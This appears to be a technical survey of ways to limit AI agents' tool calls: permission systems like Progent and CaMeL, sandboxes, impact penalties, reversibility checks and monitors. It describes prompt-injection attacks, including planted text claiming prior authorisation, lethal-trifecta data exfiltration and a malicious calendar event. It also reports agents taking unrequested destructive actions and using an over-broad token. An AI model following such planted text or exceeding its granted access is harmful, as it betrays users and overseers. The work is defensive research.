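In the original tests by Shi and colleagues with GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of the users' tasks with Progent as without it.

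These tests automatically approved every proposed change, to simulate a careless user, so the results don't depend on the guarantee that an agent's powers can't grow without approval. They show that the model writing the rules rarely granted what the attackers wanted. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%, and human review of the rules reduced that rate to zero. Only 6% of the changes would have needed approval.

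Later tests of Progent by other teams found larger drawbacks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) present rival systems, so their developers had a reason to want Progent to do badly. Narisetty and colleagues' results are for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Source and test | Attacks that succeeded with Progent | Tasks completed with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent-Sentry*, its own benchmark | 2.3% | 69.2% |
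| *Agent-Sentry*, a second benchmark | 11.6% | 93.7% |
| *SecureClaw*, AgentDojo | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| Narisetty and colleagues, part of AgentDojo | 4.2% (25.8% without) | 27.1% (45.2% without) |

Progent blocked most attacks in all four tests, but its effect on ordinary work varied widely. The 60.8% may be weak evidence of Progent's own effect, since SecureClaw completed exactly the same number of tasks. *PACE* (2026), which presents another rival to Progent, reports that its system allowed fewer successful attacks and completed more tasks than Progent with each of three models on AgentDojo.

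Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent reduced successful attacks on banking tasks from 19.0% to 1.9% without affecting the agent's ordinary work. On office tasks, no attacks succeeded even without Progent, but adding it cut the completion rate from 56.3% to 28.5%. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The same small model wrote the rules, whereas GPT-4o wrote them in the original tests, so poor rules are a likely reason for the difference in results.

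Narisetty and colleagues, whose company sells security tools of this kind, also tried an attack aimed at Progent's weak point. The planted text described the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorized, so that the model would allow it when updating the rules. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. The gentler wording may have been less persuasive to the agent, so this is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a determined attacker.

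Progent did worst with an agent that types shell commands. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, adapted Progent to split each command into its parts and check them against a permitted list. The adaptation did not clearly reduce attacks, and on three of the four models with results for ordinary work, the agent completed 64% to 75% fewer tasks. *INFUSE* tested this adaptation rather than Progent as published. But rules about arguments work best when a tool has a few arguments with clear meanings, and a shell command can contain a whole program.

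*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing rules by hand. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that users will make errors if they have to translate their needs into a very different language. When a model writes the rules, the user avoids this translation but has to trust the model's rules.

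### Annotations and a sandbox in Codex CLI

Daniel Vaughan's April 2026 guide, *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, combines declarations with restrictions. MCP annotations influence when Codex CLI asks for approval, as the tests of host programs also showed. The operating system enforces a separate sandbox, using Landlock on Linux and comparable mechanisms on macOS and Windows. A false annotation can remove an approval prompt, but it doesn't loosen the sandbox.

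Users can also turn off all tools from a particular app that have `destructiveHint` set to true. This is a hard block, but it depends on the server's own declaration. If the developer of `archive_project` sets the hint to false, the tool can still run even though it is destructive.

For some tools, users can choose "Allow and remember", which skips the prompt for the rest of the session. Codex CLI records the server, the connector and the tool's name, but not the arguments. A user who chose this option for `archive_project` while archiving Harbour would also approve later calls for any other project.

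A sandbox on the user's machine restricts a server on that machine only if it encloses the server itself, and not just the commands that the agent runs. It has no control over a server that runs somewhere else. Vaughan's conclusion that even a malicious server with false annotations can't get past the sandbox and an additional review by a language model, if the user has configured both properly, is therefore too strong.

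### Remote tools

Many MCP servers run remotely, outside the host's sandbox. If `archive_project` runs on its developer's machines, the company controls only what it sends to the tool and which credentials it provides.

A narrow credential can still enforce N1, because the company's drive checks the credential. The company could issue a token that covers only Harbour and its archive folder and expires after an hour. If the server then followed the shortcut to the templates, the drive would refuse the request. This works only if the drive's provider offers such narrow tokens. At PocketOS, the agent had found a token that covered the whole account.

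No credential for the drive can enforce N2 or N3 on a remote server. Once the server has read the member list, it can send the notice through its developer's own mail system. It can also keep copies of any files it has read, and revoking the token won't delete those copies.

The company can reduce this risk by withholding information as well as power. Archiving a folder doesn't require reading its contents or its member list. If the drive offers a permission to move files without opening them, the server could archive Harbour without receiving the files' contents or the client's identity. Its developer could still email anyone, but the message could reveal only what the server had received in the request and the drive's replies.

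## Side effects that no declaration lists

The restrictions described so far depend on someone working out in advance what a tool may affect. A closed permitted list excludes effects nobody thought of only if they fall outside the list. If an agent may write to Harbour's folder, the list won't stop it from overwriting the only signed copy of a contract there. AI researchers have therefore tried to make agents avoid needless damage without a list of what to leave alone.

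### A general penalty on impact

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts to actions that earn more. If the reward depends only on moving the box quickly, breaking the vase doesn't lower it, and the robot will break the vase if that is faster. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to penalize every possible disruption separately.

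One proposed remedy is to penalize an agent for any change it makes to the environment. The same penalty could serve many tasks, because knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is cleaning or painting. The idea assumes that people have already arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them, so a random change is more likely to do harm than good.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

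$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $d$ measures how far the resulting state is from a baseline state $s'$, which the designer has to choose. The weight $\beta$ sets how large the penalty for that distance is. An agent asked to make an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward outweighs the penalty, but it will walk around a vase if the detour reduces its reward only slightly.

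Counting the differences between two states is a poor choice for $d$, because the count depends on how the program describes the world. As Amodei and colleagues point out, a spinning fan can be described as constant or as constantly changing. Later researchers instead measured what the agent could still do after an action.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure how much harder an action makes it to reach other states. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

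$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If the discount $\gamma_r$ is 1, $R$ is the chance of ever getting there. If it is below 1, distant states count as less reachable. Relative reachability is the average loss over all $m$ states $z$, where $c$ is the current state and $b$ the baseline:

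$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{z} \max\big(0,\; R(b; z) - R(c; z)\big)$$

Suppose a folder holds two templates, A and B, and an agent can delete either but can't restore it. The folder has four possible states: both templates, only A, only B, and empty. With $\gamma_r = 1$ and the full folder as the baseline, the penalties are:

| Action | States still reachable | States lost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
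| Do nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete A | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Delete both | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. Deleting either template incurs the maximum penalty of 1, so once an agent has deleted one, the measure gives it no reason to keep the other.

If the folder had a recycle bin, every state would remain reachable and the penalty for deleting A would be zero. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the penalty would instead be about 0.05, because restoring the template takes an extra step.

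### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, $R_1$ to $R_n$, that it doesn't pursue. For each one the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the most reward it could still collect for that goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The penalty compares this with doing nothing:

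$$\mathrm{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{nothing})\big|$$

The agent divides the penalty by a scale, $\sum_i Q_i(s,\text{nothing})$, which is the total it could still collect for the extra goals by doing nothing. It then multiplies the result by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts it from the task reward $R$:

$$\text{adjusted reward} = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{penalty}}{\text{scale}}$$

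Suppose an agent would earn 1 point for freeing disk space by deleting template A, and has these extra goals:

| Extra goal | Attainable if it does nothing | Attainable if it deletes A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a contract from template A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Write an invoice from template B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Store a large video | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The penalty is 12 and the scale is 20. With $\lambda = 0.5$, deleting A earns $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$, so the agent deletes it. With $\lambda = 2$, deleting A earns $-0.2$, so the agent does better leaving it alone.

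The extra goals don't have to include the one the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random because they expected many goals to depend on the same things. Broken factory equipment, for example, makes it harder to make any kind of product.

The penalty is designed to count gains in ability as well as losses, so the third row of the table counts against the agent even though its ability to store videos improved. An agent that disables its own off switch is better able to pursue almost every goal than if it had been shut down, and a penalty on losses alone would miss that.

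### What counts as no impact

Each choice of baseline creates its own bad incentive.

- **The starting state.** The agent compares the world with how it was at the start, so changes made by others count against it. In a small game by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. An agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt, because once someone eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. On a shared drive, such an agent might revert colleagues' edits.
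- **Inaction from the start.** The agent compares the world with what would have happened if it had never acted. In another game, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to destruction. The vase breaks in the imagined world without the agent, so an intact vase counts as impact for as long as it survives. The agent collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. An office agent that had saved a folder from a scheduled deletion would have the same reason to delete it afterwards.
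- **Stepwise inaction.** The agent compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. It pays for each change only once, so it has no reason to undo its own work. But if it puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks several steps later, when doing nothing would no longer save it. The agent therefore has to simulate what follows from acting and from not acting, and compare the two.

Stepwise inaction also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would cause a crash that spilled any coffee in the car, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling it. The same problem arises when an agent is halfway through archiving a project.

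### The gridworld experiments

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves around a small board. Krakovna and colleagues scored each result from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best outcome. The table gives the scores for relative reachability with a discount. In the Box game, the agent must move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner, where the box would get stuck.

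| Game | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | high | high |
| Vase | 0.98 | high | 0 | high |
| Box | 0 | high | high | high |

The Box game was the only one in which the penalty prevented damage that the agent would otherwise have caused. In the other two, the agent did well without any penalty and behaved badly when the penalty used the wrong baseline. The researchers also tried eight weights for each penalty in each game and kept the one with the best final performance on a score that the agent couldn't see. A designer who can't list the side effects has no such score for choosing the weight.

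Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, with 30 random extra goals in each run. Attainable utility preservation with a stepwise inaction baseline got the best outcome in all five. The original version of relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline, did so in three, and an agent with no penalty did so in two. The researchers attributed their method's advantage over relative reachability to its baseline and to penalizing gains as well as losses. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with both changes.

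The weight $\lambda$ again mattered greatly. When it was above 1, the agent never reached its goal. Reaching the goal ended the game, so the agent could no longer pursue anything else, and this made the penalty as large as the scale. Success would therefore have earned the agent $1 - \lambda$, which is negative.

Relative reachability is also impractical outside small games, because it compares every pair of states. A drive with 1,000 files, each either present or deleted, has $2^{1000}$ states, or about $10^{301}$.

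### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. In its way are fragile green patterns that are worth no points, and one careless step can set off changes far across the board. The benchmark has 100 fixed levels of each type.

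To measure side effects, the researchers run the board for another 1,000 steps after the agent finishes, and do the same with a copy on which the agent never acted. They score the agent by how far living cells would have to move to turn one average pattern into the other, so a perfectly safe agent scores zero.

Agents without a penalty learned the tasks but kept damaging green patterns. A penalty based on the starting state helped somewhat on still boards, but safety remained poor. Larger penalty weights made the agents do almost nothing. On boards where new cells appear at random, the penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the sources of those cells to keep the board unchanged.

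Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks. They used a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares the results with the same learning method without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects remaining | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 27.8% | higher |
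| Remove patterns, easy | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns with random new cells | 39% | 11% higher |

The gains were large but varied between runs. On the first task, the same settings left 27.8% of the side effects in one set of runs and just over half in a separate set. The main tests also used boards the agents had trained on. When the researchers raised the weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

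Later work adapted this idea. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent meant to carry over to other tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaced the extra goals with scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller language models, and adjusted the weight during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

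### Learning which actions are reversible

A narrower approach is to avoid only actions that nobody can undo. But Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that identifying those actions requires a working knowledge of the environment's physics, which an agent in the usual learning setup doesn't have.

In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues proposed learning reversibility from the order of events. They train a network to tell which of two moments from the agent's past experience came first. If a vase is always whole before it is broken, the network can order the two moments with confidence, which suggests that the change can't be undone. The network can only guess when the order varies, as with a door that is sometimes open before it is closed and sometimes after. Nobody has to label actions as reversible, because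 the recordings already contain the order of events.

This method can treat a reversible action as permanent because nobody happened to reverse it in the recordings. For example, if the staff have never restored a file from the recycle bin, deletion always comes last in the recordings and looks permanent. *Learning to Undo* (2025) notes that the method also considers only a fixed span of time, so it can miss a reversal that takes longer, and that it applies one threshold to every kind of action. *Learning to Undo* instead keeps a running estimate based on whether the agent has managed to return to the earlier state.

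### POLAR

Agents that call tools can't safely learn by breaking things, but their designers usually know what the tools do. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that blocks tool calls that are hard to reverse. A person, called the curator, first declares how each tool that changes something can be undone. Each declaration has a score, in which $w$ is the curator's confidence between 0 and 1:

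| Declared relation | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the change exactly | $w$ | none among the airline tools |
| The change is reversible while a condition holds | $w$ if it holds, otherwise 0 | changing the bags on a booking |
| Another tool reverses the change at a cost | $w \times (1 - \mathit{loss})$ | changing flights and paying the price difference |
| The call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | spending a single-use certificate |
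| The call reaches someone outside the system | 0 | emailing a certificate |

Before a call runs, POLAR looks up the declarations, checks any conditions against the current data, and tries to assemble a sequence of steps that would undo the change. The sequence scores as low as its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, a change with $w = 0.9$ and a loss of 0.2 scores 0.72, so POLAR blocks it. POLAR doesn't test the undo steps, so a passing score means only that they should work if the declarations are right.

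The curator's instructions list the possible relations in order, and the curator must use the first that fits, starting with whether another tool exactly reverses the change. If the company has a tool that moves a project back, the curator would stop there for the original `archive_project` and never reach the later question about messages to outsiders. The courtesy notice would then go undeclared, and POLAR would allow the call.

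Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench's customer-service tasks, attempting 150 runs for each combination of model and domain. The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations:

| Domain | Models that improved | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

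The two models that did best without POLAR both did worse with it on airline and retail tasks. In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations because they have effects outside the system, but customers often ask for these effects. Across all domains, POLAR blocked 1,745 calls, 52% because it found no way to undo them and 48% because of an outside effect. Nobody labelled these calls as harmful or harmless, so the test doesn't show how much damage POLAR prevented.

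One result suggests that the reversibility score may contribute nothing. The researchers ran a version that accepted only exact reversals, and since the airline tools have none, it refused nearly every change. This version raised the average reward of the one model they tested by 0.087, while the full system raised it by 0.080 in the same set of tests. Refusing changes indiscriminately can raise the average reward if many tasks should end with the booking unchanged.

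### How benchmarks count unrequested changes

People who build a test know what the agent should change, so they can count every other change as a side effect. Each test works like a list of permitted changes for a single task. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, runs an agent's code on nine simulated applications and then checks the final state of their databases. Kovalenko and Redchych describe how its tests check for unintended changes as well as the requested result. WorkBench similarly flags a side effect whenever the agent's changes to a database differ from the correct ones.

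A check of the final state misses what happened along the way. An agent can pass after deleting a file and recreating it, or after sending a message that leaves no trace in the database. The Berkeley leaderboard has this weakness too. When Kovalenko and Redchych counted any conversation with an unrequested destructive call as a failure, the top open model's success rate fell by 14.5 percentage points. The ranking of the 11 open models barely changed, so the ordinary leaderboard still shows which models are more capable, but it overstates how often they succeed without such calls.

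ClawsBench, published in 2026, tests office agents on imitation email, calendar and document services. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, the agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs, even with all the supporting instructions and software that the benchmark provides. It has few tasks, and unsafe actions are a broader category than unrequested changes, so these rates aren't comparable with the leaderboard's 14.5 points.

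All these counts depend on a correct answer written in advance. No such answer exists when an agent archives a real project, so a company can use a benchmark to choose a model but not to stop an unrequested change when it happens.

### Penalties and declarations compared

An impact penalty can cover effects that nobody has named, provided the agent's model of the world includes them. At PocketOS, a penalty based on what the agent believed about the volume would probably have been small. Similarly, once a client has read the courtesy notice, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the client doesn't know about it, so relative reachability should count this as a loss. But a model that records only files and folders would not include this change.

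A large enough task reward can also outweigh a penalty, so that the agent scores higher by causing the damage, and the experiments show how sensitive its behaviour is to the penalty's weight. N1 has no weight, so it forbids moving another project's templates however valuable the task is. A tester can also refute N1 with one comparison of the drive, whereas an agent that causes damage and accepts the penalty hasn't violated anything. But N1 permits the agent to overwrite the signed contract in Harbour's own folder, which a penalty would discourage.

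POLAR comes closest to combining the two approaches, since it calculates a graded score from declarations. However, it only checks the score against a pass mark and doesn't weigh it against the value of the task. It also can't penalize an effect that the curator left out. A 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh combines a permitted list with human judgment. As Krakovna and colleagues describe it, the agent may change some features of its environment and asks its supervisor about changing others. Neither system adds a general impact penalty to an enforced permitted list. Combining the two could confine the agent to Harbour's two folders and discourage needless changes inside them.

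A company can get much of the same benefit for files by making changes reversible. If the drive keeps old versions, someone can recover the overwritten contract regardless of what the agent believed or what weight its designer chose. Railway's 48-hour delay does the same for deleted volumes. Neither measure helps with messages, which the company still has to block before they go out.

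## Forbidden effects that arise across several calls

An agent may make dozens of calls for one task. Together, these calls can cause an effect that the company forbids, even if each one complies with its tool's declaration. Whether this can happen depends on the kind of effect.

### Which declarations survive combination

Suppose an agent has several tools, and none of them ever writes outside Harbour's folder. No sequence of their calls will write outside it either, because a sequence has only the effects of its calls:

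$$\mathit{effects}(t_1; t_2; \dots; t_n) \subseteq \mathit{effects}(t_1) \cup \dots \cup \mathit{effects}(t_n)$$

The same reasoning works for N2. If no tool contacts anyone, no sequence of calls does. A company that has established one of these declarations for every tool doesn't have to examine sequences of calls. With 20 tools, there are already 8,000 possible sequences of three calls.

Each declaration must hold in every state that the other tools can create. A tool that writes to any path beginning with the folder's name may comply with N1 until another tool adds a shortcut inside the folder that points to the shared templates. Its declaration was false from the start, but tests without shortcuts could not have revealed this.

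Combining tools can violate N3, the ban on new readers, even when every tool's declaration is true. For example, a tool called `read_file` returns a file to the agent of a user who may open it, and has no network connection. Another tool, `send_message`, sends any text to any address but can't open files. Neither tool alone lets an agent leak a contract, but an agent with both can read the contract and send it to a competitor. The model carries the text from one call to the next, so neither tool's developer could have prevented the leak. As Odersky and colleagues point out, approving each step separately doesn't help if every step is permitted.

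### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the combination that lets an outsider steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The attacker plants an instruction in the content, and the model follows it by fetching the private data and sending it out.

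The March post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers applies this to tool annotations. Whether a tool called `search_emails` is dangerous depends on the agent's other tools. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the maintainers treat risk as a property of the session, meaning one continuous piece of work by an agent. They cite a demonstrated attack that needed only a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine.

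The maintainers quote a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggested marking tools that read private data, process untrusted content or can send data out. The host would then block any chain of actions that combines all three. MCP's current hints can't support this rule because none of them marks private data, though the labels proposed in SEP-1913 would.

Private information can also leak without an attacker. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. A rule that blocks only the full trifecta would allow this, because the agent never read anything written by an outsider.

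### What a monitor can enforce

A host that checks a session call by call acts as a monitor: it has access to the steps so far and can stop the agent before the next one. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it has no information about what a program will do later or what it would have done with different data. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens, where the bad thing occurs within a finite part of a single run and no later step can correct it.

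One of Schneider's examples forbids sending a message after reading a file. A monitor needs only two states to enforce it:

| State | The agent reads a file | The agent sends a message |
|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | allow, and change to "file read" | allow |
| File read | allow | stop |

A rule that something must eventually happen is not a safety property, because there is no point at which the agent has definitely broken it. An agent that must notify everyone whose meeting it moves, for example, could always send the notices later. The rule becomes a safety property if it sets a deadline or requires the notices to go out before any other call. Even then, a monitor that can only stop the agent can't ensure that the notices are sent.

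When several monitors watch the same agent, together they enforce all their policies, so a company can add a spending limit without redesigning its rule about messages.

### Why secrecy depends on two runs

Showing a breach of noninterference, the strict form of secrecy, takes two runs, so noninterference is not a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such policies hyperproperties. A hyperproperty applies to the set of all runs that a system can produce, whereas an ordinary rule permits or forbids each run individually.

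Suppose two agents each read a file that records whether the company has accepted a client's bid. Each agent then emails the client about their next meeting:

| The file records | Agent A sends | Agent B sends |
|---|---|---|
| Bid accepted | "See you on Tuesday" | "See you on Tuesday" |
| Bid rejected | "See you on Tuesday" | "See you on Wednesday" |

Agent A reveals nothing. Agent B reveals the decision to any client who has noticed the pattern, although neither message mentions the bid.

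If the company accepted the bid, the two agents' logs are identical, so a monitor has to treat them alike. Stopping only the Wednesday message would not protect the secret, because a client who hears nothing can draw the same conclusion. A monitor that can only stop messages therefore has to block the Tuesday message too, including Agent A's harmless one. Schneider notes more generally that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy. One such policy, "no sending after reading a file", would stop most office agents from doing their work.

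A new version of a program can also leak a secret even if it does nothing the old version couldn't do. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing at random. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. A new version that always outputs the secret bit reveals it every time. A rule that new releases may only remove effects therefore protects N1 and N2 but not secrecy.

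Clarkson and Schneider show how to check policies that a fixed number of runs can refute, by treating that many copies of the system as a single system. A tester could use this method by running an agent twice, changing only the secret file, and comparing the messages. But a language model's wording can vary between runs even if the file stays the same, so the tester would have to fix the model's random choices or compare many runs.

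### How CaMeL tracks information

A monitor can be less strict if it can track which data a message contains. Information-flow tracking does this by attaching labels to data and copying them to anything computed from it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, applies this technique to agents. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text.

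*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) and *CaMeLoT* (2026) explain the parts. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Harbour's notes to the reviewer named in the minutes. The planning model sees the request, but not the files, and might write this program:

```text
minutes = read_file("harbour/minutes")
address = ask_reader("Find the reviewer's email address", minutes)
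notes   = read_file("harbour/notes")
send_email(address, notes)
```

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
2. For `ask_reader`, it passes the minutes to another model that has no tools. An instruction hidden in the minutes may fool this model, but the model can only return a value.
3. The interpreter stores each value with two tags, one for its sources and one for the people who may read it. The planning model can use `address` in its program without ever seeing it.
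4. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

Keeping the models apart stops planted text from changing the plan, but an outsider could still replace the reviewer's address with their own. The tags are meant to catch this. A policy for `send_email` could allow a message only if

$$\mathit{recipient} \in \mathit{readers}(\mathit{notes})$$

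The outsider is not allowed to read the notes, so the interpreter blocks the call. This is close to N3, applied when the data would leave. The interpreter also blocks the call if the recipient is a genuine reviewer who lacks access to the notes, unless the policy makes an exception.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in the AgentDojo benchmark, and agents completed tasks about as well as without it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL checks where data came from, which a sandbox doesn't do. If a sandbox lets an agent send email at all, a planted instruction can still have it send sensitive data in a plausible message.

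One drawback is that the company has to write the policies and keep the lists of readers accurate. Another is that the planning model, by design, can't read the files, so it can't easily handle a request such as "do whatever Anna's email asks". *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises using a restricted form of Python for the plans, because features such as exceptions make it hard to check a plan in advance. It recommends a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

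Later systems do more of the checking before anything runs. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. *SPA* (2026) checks the labels through a whole plan and is designed for agents that keep information between requests. Labels on copied data alone would miss the leak in Agent B's message, because the word "Wednesday" doesn't come from the bid file. When a plan branches on secret data, however, *SPA* applies the secret's label to the steps in both branches, so it would reject an email to the client from either one.

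All these systems, like TACIT's wrapped secrets, can track only the data that passes through them, so they would not track the files that `archive_project` moves inside its own server.

### Labels and rules for MCP tools

Doshi and colleagues propose requiring MCP servers to supply the labels. Each server would declare what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Unlike the current true-or-false hints, a label could have the value "unsure", which a host could treat as a reason to ask the user.

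To choose the rules, they adapt a safety-engineering method used in aviation, which looks for harm caused by interactions between parts that work correctly. Developers list the people affected, what those people value, and how the system could cause its loss. For the calendar agent this produces two specifications. An email must not contain anything private from its recipient, and every change to an event must be followed directly by one email to each attendee. The host enforces them with four kinds of rule:

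| Kind of rule | What the host does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | refuses | private details in an email |
| Mustlist | requires | an email to each attendee after a change |
| Allowlist | proceeds without asking | the first such email to each attendee |
| Confirmation | asks the user | including private information after all |

By default, every detail of an event is private from people not attending it. The host therefore doesn't have to classify the title of a medical appointment as sensitive, which a filter based on a language model might fail to do.

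The rules can conflict, though. Doshi and colleagues mention a conservative policy that blocks all email once the agent has listed the user's events. The agent has to list them to find the clash, so under this policy it could move the meeting but not send the required notices. They suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. Without a step like this, anything the model has read could influence what it writes, so the host would have to treat every later email as private.

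Doshi and colleagues tested the design as a logical model in Alloy, a program that searches for counterexamples among all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify the attendees under the rules. These results support the logic of the rules for these three tools, provided that the labels are correct. The researchers had not yet built a program that enforces the rules on a real agent, so nobody has measured how many useful calls it would block or how often it would interrupt the user. The labels would also come from the server, and the researchers expect that tools on an open market would need certification or trusted vendors.

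### Duplicated payments and withdrawn offers

Repeated calls to a single tool can also add up to a forbidden effect. Trofimov and Novikov describe eight anomalies, which are patterns in which calls may each work as intended but leave the wrong overall result:

| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | An agent pays the same invoice twice. |
| Missing effect | An agent completes an order, wrongly assuming that the payment went through. |
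| Orphaned compensation | An agent refunds a payment without knowing whether it happened. |
| Uncompensated residue | An agent abandons a trip but can't return the plane ticket. |
| Premature effect | An agent sends a job offer, and the manager then refuses approval. |
| Contaminated speculation | An agent sends invitations naming a room that an abandoned plan had reserved. |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible changes to the same document. |
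| Phantom compensation | A supplier has already acted on an offer that the agent withdraws. |

The duplicated payment happens like this:

1. The agent calls `pay_invoice`, and the payment goes through.
2. The connection fails before the reply arrives, so the agent doesn't know the outcome.
3. The agent calls `pay_invoice` again, and a second payment goes through.

The tool did what its description promised both times. The agent's other choices are no safer. If it assumes that the payment worked, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it asks for a refund, it may receive one for a payment that never went through. If it gives up without a refund, it may have paid for an order it abandoned. Waiting avoids a wrong choice but leaves the task unfinished.

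An agent might offer to buy 500 chairs, then withdraw the offer after the supplier has ordered timber to make them. Even if the supplier accepts the withdrawal, the timber order still stands, and no tool can cancel it on the agent's behalf because the agent didn't place it. The company could have prevented the loss only by controlling when the supplier saw the offer. In a negotiation even that may be impossible, because the agent has to make an offer to find out how the other side responds.

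Trofimov and Novikov state four limits on what any program can guarantee when it can only call tools and can't change them:

1. If a tool provides no reliable way to settle whether a call took effect, no program can both finish the task and rule out duplicates, missing effects, mistaken refunds and leftovers.
2. If two agents cause irreversible effects whose order matters, no general method can repair a conflict afterwards. Something has to put the calls in order beforehand.
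3. Undoing an effect does not undo an outsider's reaction to it.
4. If a task has irreversible effects in several separate tools, no program can guarantee that either all of them happen or none do. It may crash after sending an email and before making the payment that the email announces.

A tool's developer can remove some of these limits by adding functions. For example, a payment service could let the agent check whether a particular payment went through. But MCP's annotations provide no way to declare such a function. The protocol's November 2025 revision added an experimental feature called tasks, which gives the host a reference it can use to check on a long-running call. If the connection fails before the reference arrives, the host still has no way to check on the call.

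### Idempotency keys

A long-established way to prevent duplicates is an idempotency key, a string that the caller attaches to a request and reuses if it retries. The service carries out at most one request per key and answers any repeat with the original result.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents cope with and without keys. Nine models worked on tasks such as billing customers and announcing releases, using six simulated services. Li injected faults into the connection and kept a ledger of every effect, which allowed an exact count of duplicates over 25,930 runs. Only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed keys accepted them. These are the results for the six strongest models, which Li had told to do everything exactly once:

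| What happened to the original request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
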